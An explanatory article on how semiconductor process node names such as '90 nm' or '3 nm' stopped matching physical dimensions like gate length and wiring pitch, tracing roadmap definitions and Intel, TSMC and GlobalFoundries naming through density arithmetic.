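# How Chip Process Names Stopped Matching Physical Sizes, and What That Means for AI Metrics

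## What a process node name used to measure

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, sold under a name such as "7 nm" or "Intel 4". Most of these names look like lengths, since nm stands for nanometer, a millionth of a millimeter. Until some point in the 1990s, the name gave the actual length of a feature on the chip, which an engineer could measure with a good enough microscope.

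Process names no longer match physical sizes. TSMC, the largest maker of chips designed by other firms, marked the start of volume production of its "3 nm" generation in December 2022. In the version meant for most customers, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next is 48 nm and the tightest wires repeat every 23 nm, according to WikiChip's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023). None of the lengths that determine how many transistors fit on the chip is close to 3 nm. The Belgian research center imec also puts the gate-to-gate distance of the 2026 "2 nm" class at about 48 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

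### A cut through the chip

A transistor is a switch. Current flows between two regions of silicon, the source and the drain, through a short stretch of silicon called the channel. The gate sits over the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer, and the voltage on the gate turns the current on or off. A modern chip has billions of transistors in the surface of a piece of silicon, connected into circuits by more than a dozen layers of metal wiring above them.

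A vertical cut through a row of transistors, along the direction of current flow, crosses a metal contact, which brings current down from the wiring, then a thin insulating wall called the spacer, and then the gate. Another spacer and another contact follow, and the pattern repeats. In FinFETs, the transistors used in leading chips from 2011, the channel stands up as a thin fin with the gate on three sides, but a cut in this direction shows much the same sequence.

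The cut contains two of the lengths that matter. The gate length is the distance the gate spans between source and drain. The contacted gate pitch is the smallest distance from one transistor's gate to the next, with room for an electrical contact between them. An analysis on the trade site SemiWiki breaks the pitch into its parts:

contacted gate pitch = gate length + contact width + 2 × spacer thickness

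The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is a forecast that chip engineers write together under the IEEE, a professional engineering association. Its chapter *More Moore* (2020) projects that the gate length will level off at around 12 nm and the gate pitch at 38 nm, because about 14 nm must stay free for the contact. That leaves 12 nm for two spacers, or 6 nm each. Even at this expected limit, the gate takes up less than a third of the pitch, so a chipmaker can shorten the gate considerably without packing the transistors much closer together.

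The other lengths are measurements of the wiring. Metal pitch is the smallest center-to-center distance between neighboring wires in the tightest wiring layer. Half-pitch is half the center-to-center distance between neighboring lines in a dense row of parallel lines. If the lines and gaps have the same width, the half-pitch is the width of one line.

Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of chip area, in millions per square millimeter (MTr/mm²). WikiChip calculates about 215.6 MTr/mm² for the densest ordinary logic on TSMC's "3 nm" process. That works out to about 4,600 nm² per transistor, the area of a square 68 nm on a side. Samuel K. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* cites Brian Cline of the chip designer Arm, who regards gate pitch times metal pitch as a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy. For this process, that is 48 nm × 23 nm, or 1,104 nm².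 Everything else a working circuit needs takes up the rest of the 4,600 nm².

### One number for speed and density

The early industry had no nodes. Engineers described a process by the width of the lines it could print: Gordon Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, compared the lines of about 25 micrometers on the first integrated circuits of 1961 with the 5-micrometer lines of a 1975 memory chip. (A micrometer, µm, is 1,000 nm.)

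Chip designers cared most about gate length and half-pitch. A shorter gate made a transistor switch faster, and a smaller half-pitch let more transistors and wires fit into the same area. Through the 1970s and 1980s the two lengths were about equal. In a "1 µm" process, the gate length and wiring half-pitch were both about 1 µm, so one figure covered both speed and density. IRDS's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Executive Summary* (2020) gives this as the reason the figure became the name.

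Sources disagree on when node names stopped matching physical dimensions. Jones (2017), in *Standard Node Trend*, divided physical gate lengths by node names and found that they corresponded down to about 500 nm, after which gates shrank faster than the names. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Node By Any Other Name* (2014) reports that gate length and half-pitch still agreed at 0.35 µm. WikiChip's *Technology Node* dates the break to Intel's 0.25 µm process of 1997, and IRDS says the match lasted through most of the 1990s. All four accept that names matched physical dimensions at least through the 0.5 µm generation of the early 1990s, and WikiChip lists a 0.5 µm gate for Intel's 0.5 µm process.

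An official definition came late, from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the chip industry's shared forecast. According to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001), experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States agreed on the main trends for the next 15 years. The roadmap was meant to give chipmakers and their suppliers the same targets, so that a machine for printing finer lines would be ready when the factories needed it. It grew out of an American roadmap from 1992. The last edition appeared in 2015, and the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) replaced it in 2016.

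In *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, IRDS chairman Gargini (2023) dates the clear definition of a node to 1994, when it meant the half-pitch of the tightest layer on the chip, typically a wiring layer. For years that layer was on a memory chip. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) still used the half-pitch of DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's main memory, to decide when the industry had reached a node, though it noted that other kinds of chip might soon pass DRAM and set the standard instead. DRAM set the standard because memory makers competed on capacity, which came from density. The official definition therefore kept only the density part of the old meaning and dropped speed. This omission made no difference as long as gate length equaled half-pitch.

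### The rule of 0.7

With each new generation, chipmakers typically made these features 30 percent smaller. The figure comes from geometry. Suppose a transistor occupies a rectangle of width w and height h. Shrink both sides to 0.7 of their old length and the new area is

0.7w × 0.7h = 0.49wh

Shrinking a transistor's width and height to 0.7 times their previous size leaves 0.49 of its area, so the same piece of silicon holds 1/0.49, or 2.04, times as many transistors. Exactly doubling the number requires a factor of 1/√2, about 0.707, which engineers round to 0.7. If only the width shrinks to 0.7, density rises by just 43 percent.

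Over two generations, the length falls by about half and the density rises about fourfold. Kahng (2002), in slides on the 2001 ITRS, used this halving to calculate that lengths fall by 10.9 percent a year if a generation takes three years, and by 15.9 percent if it takes two.

Each name in the familiar sequence is the previous one multiplied by 0.7 and rounded. The last column of the table gives the density gain that each name would imply if it were a length, which is the square of the ratio of the old number to the new one.

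| Name (nm) | Times 0.7 | Next name (nm) | Density implied by the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 175 | 180 | 1.93× |
| 180 | 126 | 130 | 1.92× |
| 130 | 91 | 90 | 2.09× |
| 90 | 63 | 65 | 1.92× |
| 65 | 45.5 | 45 | 2.09× |
| 45 | 31.5 | 32 | 1.98× |
| 32 | 22.4 | 22 | 2.12× |

The rounding errors nearly cancel. From 250 to 22 the names imply a density gain of 129 times, and seven exact doublings make 128.

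The roadmap originally listed these generations as 130, 100, 70, 50, 35 and 25. The step from 130 to 100 is a factor of 0.77, which implies a density gain of only 1.69, and every later label carried that error forward. Kahng shows that the 2001 edition replaced the last five labels with 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22. The trade site Design & Reuse described the change as a recalibration to the precise shrink. The correction was reasonable, and no factory had to change anything because the industry was choosing these names years before it had chips to measure.

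### Moore's law, and why the names seemed to confirm it

Moore's law began as a statement about cost. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Gordon Moore, 1965) asked how many components a circuit should contain to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and package, but past a certain point too many of the finished circuits are defective and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cheapest size was 50 components. That number had been roughly doubling every year, and Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years. At that pace, it would reach about 1,000 components in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

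In 1975 Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, examined where the growth had come from. Doubling every year since the first planar transistor in 1959 amounted to 16 doublings, or about 65,000-fold growth. Larger chips explained a factor of 20, and finer lines and gaps explained about 32, for a combined factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to better circuit and device design, such as giving less of the surface to isolation and wiring and more to working components. Smaller dimensions had supplied five of the 16 doublings by this accounting.

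Moore used the same breakdown to revise his forecast. He thought chips could keep getting larger and lines finer as before, but that clever design could increase the number of components by at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that by the end of the decade the number of components would double about every two years instead of every year. Most people now have this version of Moore's law in mind.

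Both versions count components on a chip rather than measuring length. Length matters because smaller components can be packed more densely. Moore tracked the finer lines by averaging the width of a line and the gap beside it, which engineers now call the half-pitch, as Semiconductor Digest points out. Because clever design was expected to contribute less, more of the growth in component count had to come from shrinking. Reducing lines and gaps to 0.7 times their previous width roughly doubles the number of components that fit on a chip of the same size.

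A node name that shrinks to 0.7 of the previous one every two years appears to follow Moore's law. A reader who takes the name for a length and squares 0.7 gets about half the area per transistor, which implies that density doubles every two years. The names also fall along a straight line on a semi-log plot, where equal vertical steps represent equal multiples. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore remarked that the term "Moore's law" had come to refer to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that forms a straight line on such a plot.

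While the name was a measurement, a straight line on the plot was evidence that circuit lines were shrinking at a steady rate. A company that had shrunk them only to 0.8 of their old width, rather than 0.7, would have had to use a larger number, and the plot would have bent. If a manufacturer instead gets the new name by multiplying the old one by 0.7, the plot stays straight whatever happens on the chip, so it is no longer evidence of steady shrinking.

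WikiChip calls node names "effectively a self-fulfilling prophecy driven by Moore's Law". The ITRS glossary reproduced in Allan (2010) acknowledges that people have said the same of the law itself, but applied to the law, the phrase describes something different. In *Moore's Law extended*, a Semiconductor Digest interview, Gordon Moore observed that if the industry could stay on the roadmap of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American forerunner of the ITRS, it would essentially stay on the curve. A shared schedule like this puts pressure on every company to print finer lines by a given date. If they succeed, competitors and customers can measure the finer lines on the silicon. As long as gate length and half-pitch were equal, measuring either gave the same result.

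## Gate length and wiring pitch diverge, 1994 to 2005

Gate length and half-pitch diverged in the 1990s because processor makers shortened the gate while memory makers reduced the pitch. Processor makers were competing on clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs through each second, and memory makers were competing on capacity and price.

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, with a single transistor controlling access to it. As ITRS explained in 2003, DRAM was a commodity, and its makers had to keep chips small to keep costs down. They could not shrink the capacitor along with everything else, because it still had to hold enough charge. They relied on better cell designs and a smaller pitch, since faster transistors would not have increased the number of bits on a chip.

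Processor performance depended mainly on gate length and the number of wiring layers. A designer who ran short of room for wires could add another layer, so processor makers had less reason to pack wires tightly within each layer.

Chipmakers could also shorten the gate without waiting for better printing machines. These machines project the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating called resist, and etching then carves the pattern into the material underneath. Around the middle of the decade, chipmakers also began etching away the ends of the gate, which made it shorter than the printed line (IEEE Spectrum, 2013). Each gate then had a printed gate length in the resist and a smaller physical gate length on the finished chip. ITRS first gave the physical length its own row in its 2000 tables.

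Etching narrows lines but does not reduce their pitch. Lines 130 nm wide with 130 nm gaps have a pitch of 260 nm. Etching each line down to 70 nm widens each gap to 190 nm, so the pitch stays at 260 nm. If the lines are gates, the transistors switch faster, but no more of them fit on the chip.

WikiChip lists the gate lengths of Intel's earlier processes, and IEEE Spectrum gives the gate length of the 0.13 µm process, usually called "130 nm".

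| Intel process | Gate length | Gate length divided by name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 µm | 500 nm | 1.00 |
| 0.25 µm | 200 nm | 0.80 |
| 0.18 µm | 130 nm | 0.72 |
| 0.13 µm | 70 nm | 0.54 |

From the first row to the last, gate length shrank by a factor of seven, while the number in the process name shrank by a factor of less than four. The name had come to overstate the gate length. The 130 nm process had a 70 nm gate, which would have suited a name about two generations later. Intel used 0.13 µm (130 nm) because it came next in the sequence, according to IEEE Spectrum. Mark Bohr, a senior fellow at Intel, told the magazine that after a while nobody could point to one design rule that defined the name.

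### Why sources date the break differently

Accounts date the break to 1994, the mid-1990s or 1997, mostly because they refer to different dimensions and different companies.

Gargini's date of 1994 is when the official definition dropped gate length, even for chips where the two lengths still agreed. Jones compared process names with the gate lengths of finished chips and put the break at about the same time, just before the 0.35 µm generation of 1995.

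The mid-1990s date describes processor makers in general. Samuel K. Moore writes that gate length and half-pitch began to diverge then, and IEEE Spectrum treats 0.35 µm as the last generation whose name could be trusted. Processors of that generation had very similar dimensions across several companies. WikiChip's date of 1997 refers only to the gates in Intel's 0.25 µm process.

The sources still disagree about the 0.35 µm generation, which Jones places after the break and IEEE Spectrum places before it. This may be because Jones measured finished gates, whereas IEEE Spectrum describes 0.35 µm as the finest feature a company could draw on the chip.

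Memory chip names did not stop matching physical sizes at any of these dates. DRAM makers told ITRS that they reached production at half-pitches of 250 nm in 1998, 180 nm in 2000 and 130 nm in 2002.

The roadmap tables grew as gate length and wiring pitch diverged. An early American roadmap, reproduced in the National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps*, had only one row for "feature size", which started at 0.5 µm in 1992. In June 1998, *National technology roadmap for semiconductors* (1998), a review of the 1997 edition, called for better definitions of terms, especially for comparing printing machines by their specifications.

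The glossary of the next edition, ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1999), gave "technology node" two meanings, with half-pitch as the best measure for memory chips and gate length as the best measure for processors. For 1999, the year of the "180 nm" node, the target for memory half-pitch was 180 nm. The processor targets were a half-pitch of 230 nm and a gate length of 140 nm, so the node's name matched neither.

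### The average behind "90 nm"

In 2003 several makers of logic chips, such as processors, announced that they were manufacturing at "90 nm". The roadmap projected a 90 nm half-pitch for 2004, and only on memory chips. The first wiring layer of the new logic chips had a half-pitch of 110 to 120 nm.

ITRS asked leading manufacturers what the number meant. It learned that they were using an "indexed" roadmap, in which the name stood for the average of two lengths, the half-pitch for density and the printed gate length for speed:

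name = (half-pitch + printed gate length) / 2

The roadmap's figures for processors in 2003 were a half-pitch of 120 nm and a printed gate length of 65 nm, which average (120 + 65) / 2 = 92.5 nm. With a half-pitch of 110 nm the average is 87.5 nm, so the two ends of the announced range give results equally far from 90 nm. Using the physical gate length of 45 nm instead gives an average further from 90 nm, at 82.5 nm even with the 120 nm half-pitch.

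The average still gave some indication of both speed and density, as the old name had, but readers could no longer work out either length from the name. Anyone who took "90 nm" for the half-pitch, when the real one was 120 nm, would have overestimated wiring density by a factor of (120/90)², or 1.78. The average can also fall when density does not change. If a company keeps the half-pitch at 120 nm and cuts the printed gate length from 65 to 45 nm, the average drops from 92.5 to 82.5 nm.

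The same calculation comes close for the previous decade's "180 nm" node, where the 1999 targets give (230 + 140) / 2 = 185. This is weak evidence that anyone was averaging at the time, because however the company chose the name, the average will be close to the named size if gates are shorter than that size and wires are wider by a similar amount.

ITRS changed its own label and did not try to change how companies used theirs. Its 2003 tables use markers such as "hp90" and "hp65", where "hp" stands for half-pitch and the number is the tightest half-pitch of any product in the industry. DRAM was still the product with the tightest half-pitch. A company could therefore sell a "90 nm" process in 2003, a year before the industry was due to reach hp90.

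The choice of length also affected every later date. The table below gives the 2003 roadmap's targets in nanometers, with the average for each year.

| Year | Processor half-pitch | Printed gate length | Average | DRAM half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 120 | 65 | 92.5 | 100 |
| 2004 | 107 | 53 | 80 | 90 (hp90) |
| 2005 | 95 | 45 | 70 | 80 |
| 2006 | 85 | 40 | 62.5 | 70 |
| 2007 | 76 | 35 | 55.5 | 65 (hp65) |
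| 2008 | 67 | 32 | 49.5 | 57 |

Under these targets, the average passes 65 nm between 2005 and 2006. DRAM reaches 65 nm in 2007, and the processor's wiring does so after 2008. A chipmaker exactly on schedule could have announced "65 nm" in any of those years, depending on which column it used.

### Two years or three

The industry was meanwhile arguing about how long a generation lasted. Everyone accepted that a generation meant a shrink to 0.7, or to half over two generations. If each one takes T years, the change in length per year is

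0.5^(1/(2T)) − 1

which gives the yearly declines that Kahng calculated, 10.9 percent for three-year generations and 15.9 percent for two-year ones. The gap widens quickly. After ten years, a 100 nm line would be about 31 nm wide on the three-year schedule and 18 nm wide on the two-year schedule. Density would rise tenfold on the first and 32-fold on the second.

The three-year figure came from DRAM. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005) recounts that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, DRAM makers quadrupled the bits on a chip every three years while reducing the half-pitch to 0.7 times its previous value. That reduction only doubled the number of bits that fit in a given area, so the chips kept getting larger, which eventually hurt the economics. To limit this growth, many companies shortened the time between half-pitch reductions to two to two and a half years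 in the second half of the 1990s.

The roadmap's 1997 edition put 130 nm in 2003, and the 1999 edition moved it to 2002, according to the Japanese translation published by the electronics industry association JEITA. The 2000 ITRS update moved it again, to 2001, because 250 nm had apparently arrived in 1997 and 180 nm in 1999. In all three of the update's scenarios for the years after that, the industry would return to a three-year cycle.

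The 2003 edition changed the definition of production, counting a process only after customers had qualified the product. On that basis, DRAM makers reported 350 nm in 1995, 250 nm in 1998, 180 nm in 2000 and 130 nm in 2002. ITRS described this as a two-year cycle running a year late, but the three generations after 350 nm took seven years, an average of 2.3 years each. Some of the apparent acceleration in the late 1990s had come from the earlier, looser definition.

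The rate of shrinking depended on which dimension was measured. In the JEITA translation of the 1999 edition, the DRAM half-pitch stayed on a three-year cycle while processor gates shrank to 0.7 times their length every two years. Intel's gates shrank even faster, from 200 nm in the 0.25 µm process of 1997 to 70 nm in the 0.13 µm process of 2001. That is about three shrinks of 0.7 in four years, or one every 16 months, while the process name moved only two steps.

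Each side also had commercial reasons for its preferred pace. AnandTech reported that Intel presented its own version of Moore's law to the press, in which line length shrinks to 0.7 times its previous value every two years. Memory makers had less money to spend on faster scaling. Design & Reuse reported in 2001 that analysts expected DRAM revenue of $14 billion that year, down from just over $41 billion in 1995. It also reported that the first draft of the 1999 DRAM schedule was faster than the final one.

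Companies also treated the roadmap as a set of targets to beat, as ITRS acknowledged in 2003. The official schedule followed memory half-pitch. A processor maker could get ahead of it by shrinking its wiring faster, or by announcing a name that took its short gates into account. The "90 nm" announcements of 2003 came a year ahead of the official schedule, but in the table above, processor wiring does not reach 90 nm until between 2005 and 2006.

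### The roadmap drops the term

The hp markers lasted for one full edition. In 2005, ITRS stopped using the node to set the pace for the industry and instead listed each length under its own name. Its foreword explained that a single number derived from DRAM half-pitch "no longer suffices to characterize the whole semiconductor industry", and its section on pacing stated, "we no longer use the term 'technology node.'"

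One reason was flash, the memory that keeps its data when the power is off. Flash makers had learned to store twice as many bits in each cell, which raised density without changing the half-pitch. Their lines were also becoming finer than those of DRAM, with 2005 targets of 76 nm for flash and 80 nm for DRAM. But the flash figure measured silicon lines without contacts, and the old definition counted only metal lines with contacts, so the finest dense lines in the industry could not set the node.

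Processors were the other reason, because their speed still depended on gate length, and a gate needed extra etching after printing to reach its final size. The 2005 targets for processors were a 90 nm wiring half-pitch, a 54 nm printed gate and a 32 nm finished gate. ITRS concluded that highlighting any single measure of progress would be misleading.

ITRS also blamed press releases for significant confusion about what the roadmap meant by a node. Many had announced "node acceleration" based on "other, frequently undefined, criteria". ITRS accepted that others would keep using the word "node", but hoped that they would define it each time and that the roadmap itself would no longer add to the confusion.

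Two years later, ITRS (2007) wrote that the confusion "continues to be an issue". The 2005 edition had left DRAM half-pitch at the top of many tables for continuity, where readers could still mistake it for the node. The 2007 edition required only the year of first production as a heading. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2009) repeats the complaint about press releases almost word for word.

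A misquotation later gave the impression that the 2009 edition had brought the term back. Semiconductor Engineering repeated a conference slide that quoted ITRS as promising to "discontinue the practice of eliminating references" to the term, but the published text reads "continue".

Without a common node, the roadmap no longer had to set the same pace for every product. The 2009 edition put flash on a two-year cycle and DRAM on a two-and-a-half-year cycle until 2010, and processor wiring on a two-year cycle until 2013. Each was then due to slow to a three-year cycle. The targets for 2009 were a finished processor gate length of 29 nm and half-pitches of 38 nm for flash, 52 nm for DRAM and 54 nm for processor wiring.

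Chipmakers kept using the names. Intel's "65 nm" process of 2005 had a half-pitch of 105 nm and a gate length of 32 nm, according to figures Semiconductor Engineering took from an earlier IEEE Spectrum article. The averaging rule of 2003 does not produce this name. For the half-pitch and printed gate length to average 65 nm, the printed gate would have had to be 25 nm long. That is impossible because etching can only shorten a gate, and the finished gate was 32 nm. Multiplying the previous name, 90, by 0.7 gives 63, which is closer.

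## Names set by arithmetic, 2005 to 2017

Gates nearly stopped shrinking after 2005. Intel's "65 nm" process of that year had gates about 35 nm long, according to *Sub 100 nm*, an unsigned table of chip dimensions. An Intel technical paper lists 30 nm gates for the company's "32 nm" process of 2009. The number in the name halved over those two generations, but the gates shortened by only about 5 nm.

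In the mid-2000s, processors reached the practical limit on heat, which IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) puts at 120 to 130 watts. This kept clock speeds from rising past 5 to 6 GHz, however fast a single transistor could switch, so companies began designing transistors mainly to save power. Very short gates waste power by letting current leak through when the transistor should be off.

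### Better transistors without shorter gates

Chipmakers improved the transistor in other ways, beginning with strained silicon, which Intel introduced in 2003. Adding atoms of another element, such as germanium, distorts the silicon crystal, so charge moves through the channel faster and at a lower voltage.

In 2007 Intel replaced the silicon dioxide layer between the gate and the channel, which had become so thin that current leaked through it. The new layer, made of a hafnium-based material, could be thicker and still give the gate the same control over the channel. Engineers rate such a layer by the thickness of silicon dioxide that would have the same electrical effect. Intel reduced this equivalent thickness from 1.0 nm in its "45 nm" process to 0.9 nm in its "32 nm" process.

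The FinFET followed in 2011. Current flows along the three sides of the fin that the gate covers, so the channel's effective width is

2 × fin height + fin width

Intel's first fins were 34 nm high, 8 nm wide and 60 nm apart. An older transistor, whose channel lies flat, would have needed a strip of silicon 76 nm wide to match the channel width of one fin. Electronic Design's *Moore's Law Continues With 22nm 3D Transistors* reports a 37 percent gain in performance at lower voltages.

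None of these improvements required a shorter gate, and Intel kept moving the gates closer together. The years below come from an Intel presentation, and the gate pitches come from *Sub 100 nm*.

| Intel process | Year | Main change to the transistor | Gate pitch (nm) | Divided by previous pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "90 nm" | 2003 | Strained silicon | 310 | |
| "65 nm" | 2005 | Improved strain | 220 | 0.71 |
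| "45 nm" | 2007 | New insulator and metal gate | 160 | 0.73 |
| "32 nm" | 2009 | Improved insulator | 113 | 0.71 |
| "22 nm" | 2011 | FinFET | 90 | 0.80 |

Up to "32 nm", Intel's names closely tracked relative changes in gate pitch, the distance between gates, even though they were wrong as lengths. From "90 nm" to "32 nm", the number in the name fell by a factor of 2.8 and the gate pitch by a factor of 2.7. The ratios also stopped matching at the next step, when the number fell to 0.69 of its previous value and the gate pitch only to 0.80.

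### Intel's "22 nm" process

WikiChip's *22 nm lithography process* lists the main dimensions of the process that introduced the FinFET.

| Dimension | Length (nm) | Divided by 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin width | 8 | 0.36 |
| Gate length | 26 | 1.18 |
| Fin height | 34 | 1.55 |
| Metal half-pitch | 40 | 1.82 |
| Fin pitch | 60 | 2.73 |
| Contacted gate pitch | 90 | 4.09 |

None of these dimensions is 22 nm. The averaging rule behind "90 nm" does not explain the name either, since a half-pitch of 40 nm would need a printed gate of 4 nm to average 22 nm. Mark Bohr of Intel admitted in *The Status of Moore's Law* (Courtland, 2013) that no single dimension was 32, 22 or 14 nm in the processes with those names, and that some dimensions were smaller than the name while others were larger.

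Sources differ on the gate length of Intel's "22 nm" process. Bohr gave 35 nm, while *Leading Edge Silicon Devices* (James, 2015) reports that Chipworks, a company that cuts chips open and measures them, found a minimum of about 25 nm. Both may be right, because Intel put gates of several lengths on the same chip to control the voltage at which each transistor switches, according to SemiAccurate. Both figures are above 22 nm, whereas ten years earlier the gates in Intel's "130 nm" process were barely half as long as the name implied. The numbers in the names kept falling after the gates stopped shrinking, so with "22 nm" the name began to understate the gate length.

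The name also overstated the gain in density. Going from 32 to 22 implies 2.12 times as many transistors in the same area. The gain calculated from the change in gate pitch times metal pitch was about 1.76 times. Intel's SRAM cells, the small memory circuits built into processors, shrank to between 0.62 and 0.65 of their former area, a gain of 1.5 to 1.6 times.

Density in finished products may have grown even less than the pitches allowed. Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, told Courtland that designers were adding circuits to correct errors and compensate for variation between transistors, and that these circuits took up space. Kahng's group found that, with them included, density had grown by a factor of about 1.6 per generation since 2007 instead of doubling. Over three generations, density would grow by a factor of about 4 instead of 8.

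### The 70 percent account

According to the 2020 roadmap, the meaning of process names changed once gate length and half-pitch had diverged. In the late 1990s, a few companies began averaging the two to advertise a smaller number, and some later used gate length alone. Eventually, companies named each new process by taking 70 percent of the number in the previous name.

This is the view of the people who write the roadmap, and they were defending their own definition of a node. The passage appears under a heading about bringing the names "back to normal", and it does not specify how particular companies named their processes.

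The stage in which companies named processes after gate length alone is hard to find among Intel's process names. Under that rule, the "130 nm" process would have been "70 nm" and the "65 nm" process about "35 nm". The "32 nm" process had 30 nm gates, so its name nearly fits, but multiplying the previous name, 45, by 0.7 also gives about 32.

The last step is easier to test. Intel's names from "65 nm" to "22 nm" all follow the rule. The table below applies the rule to Intel's next two names and to names used by two foundries, which are companies that make chips for other firms to sell.

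| Company | Previous name | Times 0.7 | Name used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 22 | 15.4 | 14 |
| Intel | 14 | 9.8 | 10 |
| TSMC | 65 | 45.5 | 40 |
| TSMC | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| TSMC | 28 | 19.6 | 20 |
| TSMC | 20 | 14 | 16 |
| TSMC | 16 | 11.2 | 10 |
| TSMC | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| GlobalFoundries | 20 | 14 | 14 |

Five of the nine names match after rounding. TSMC's "40 nm" was a "half node", which foundries often introduced after a full generation. A half node reduced all lengths to about 0.9 of their size, and 45 × 0.9 is 40.5. *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane* (James, 2023) notes that TSMC then took the usual steps from 40, each to about 70 percent of the previous number, so it sold "28 nm" while Intel and IBM sold "32 nm". The "16 nm" name departed further from the pattern, but the next name, "10 nm", returned to it, since two ordinary generations after "20 nm" would halve the number.

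The rule therefore describes the sequence well over several generations, though companies departed from it at single steps. Until 2009 Intel multiplied its names by 0.7 and its gate pitch by about the same factor, so the roadmap goes too far in calling the names completely detached from the features on the chip. The rule became misleading when companies kept applying it to processes that had not shrunk by that much.

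### From "20 nm" to "16 nm" and "14 nm"

The clearest case came when the foundries adopted the FinFET. Their "20 nm" processes still used flat transistors but already had a metal pitch of 64 nm. Intel's 80 nm pitch was about the finest that a factory could print in one exposure, so the foundries split the pattern for a layer between two slightly offset exposures. This double patterning took longer and cost more, and a further shrink would have required it on more layers.

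In September 2012 GlobalFoundries announced a "14 nm" process, 14XM, that avoided this expense. McLellan (2012), in *GlobalFoundries Announces 14nm Process*, described it as in effect a 20 nm process with new transistors at the old spacing. Subramani Kengeri, a GlobalFoundries vice president, told Courtland, "It's really a 20-nm FinFET, in a way." GlobalFoundries planned to offer 14XM one year after "20 nm" rather than the usual two, in time to match Intel's "14 nm". Clarke (2012), in *Globalfoundries' 14-nm is 'low-shrink' node*, wrote that every earlier generation in the history of chips had brought a clear saving from a smaller chip.

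TSMC did much the same and called the result "16 nm". WikiChip lists a gate pitch of 90 nm and a metal pitch of 64 nm, both unchanged from "20 nm", and SemiWiki reports the same two figures from TSMC's conference papers of 2013 and 2014. WikiChip suggests that TSMC chose 16 to reflect these relaxed pitches. If so, the name reflected them only partly, because going from 20 to 16 still implies a 1.56-fold increase in density.

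Both companies compared their new processes with "28 nm", two names back, which made the missing shrink harder to notice. TSMC's *A 16nm FinFET CMOS technology for mobile SoC and computing applications* (2013) reports twice the logic density of "28 nm". If the names were physical sizes, density would rise 3.06 times from 28 to 16 and 1.96 times from 28 to 20, so the reported doubling is about what "20 nm" alone should have delivered. GlobalFoundries reported that a processor made with 14XM would take half the area of a "28 nm" version, according to CDRinfo's *GLOBALFOUNDRIES Details 14nm-XM FinFET Technology Performance*, but it was already advertising twice the density of "28 nm" for its "20 nm" process.

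Other manufacturers did shrink their pitches. James measured gate pitches of 90 nm in Samsung's "20 nm" process and about 78 nm in its "14 nm" process, which is 0.87 times the earlier pitch. Semiconductor Digest's *IEDM Monday Was FinFET Day* (2014) reports that IBM presented a "14 nm" process with an 80 nm gate pitch and a 64 nm metal pitch. Intel adopted double patterning for its wiring at "14 nm" and reduced the metal pitch from 80 to 52 nm, according to SemiAccurate.

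| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Metal pitch (nm) | Product (nm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel "22 nm" | 90 | 80 | 7,200 |
| TSMC "20 nm" | 90 | 64 | 5,760 |
| TSMC "16 nm" | 90 | 64 | 5,760 |
| IBM "14 nm" | 80 | 64 | 5,120 |
| Intel "14 nm" | 70 | 52 | 3,640 |

Measured by the product of the two pitches, a transistor in IBM's "14 nm" process needs 1.4 times the area of one in Intel's "14 nm" process. A transistor in TSMC's "16 nm" process needs 1.6 times the area of Intel's, while the names imply 1.3. By the same measure, Intel's step from "22 nm" to "14 nm" raised density by a factor of 2.0. The names imply 2.47, because Intel had skipped past 15 and 16.

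TSMC disputed Intel's claim that its density had stalled, saying that the better transistors of "16 nm" could reduce chip area by 15 percent (Arm Community, 2014). WikiChip's figures support this for memory, where the SRAM cell shrank to 0.86 of its former area. One likely reason for the reduction is that a fin carries more current than a flat transistor in the same area, so designers can use smaller transistors for the same job. Reducing area by 15 percent would raise density by 18 percent, about a third of the 56 percent that the name implies.

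Customers gained mainly in power and speed. GlobalFoundries promised 40 to 60 percent lower active power than at "20 nm". TSMC's improved version of "16 nm", presented a year after the first, ran 15 percent faster at the same power or used 30 percent less power at the same speed, with the same disclosed pitches. Reusing the wiring also lowered the risk of delay. In DVHardware's *TSMC says Moore's Law not slowing down, talk 7nm and 10nm*, a TSMC executive named Lee said the company had avoided developing a difficult metal system and the FinFET at the same time.

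They did not get the usual cost reduction. A chip that does not shrink costs about as much as before, because the same number of chips fit on each silicon wafer. William Arnold, chief scientist of ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, told Courtland that the foundries' customers had complained about this.

### New numbers for revised processes

Foundries had long improved a process after its launch without changing the number. TSMC sold four successive versions of "28 nm", according to a forum post on SemiWiki. The 2015 version reduced transistor dimensions by another 4 percent and power by 30 percent, but TSMC distinguished it only by the letters in its name, 28HPC+.

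From about 2017, such revisions began to get their own numbers. TSMC's "12 nm" is a compact version of its "16 nm" process, and TSMC's annual report for 2019 places both in one "16nm/12nm family". If the two names were lengths, density would have increased by a factor of 1.78. The company later did the same with "6 nm", whose design rules are fully compatible with those of "7 nm". PC Gamer's *TSMC touts a 6-nanometer manufacturing process as AMD settles into 7nm* remarked that TSMC could have called it "7nm++", but that 6 nm sounds better. TSMC reports that a new set of standard circuit blocks made its logic nearly 18 percent denser, compared with the 36 percent implied by the names.

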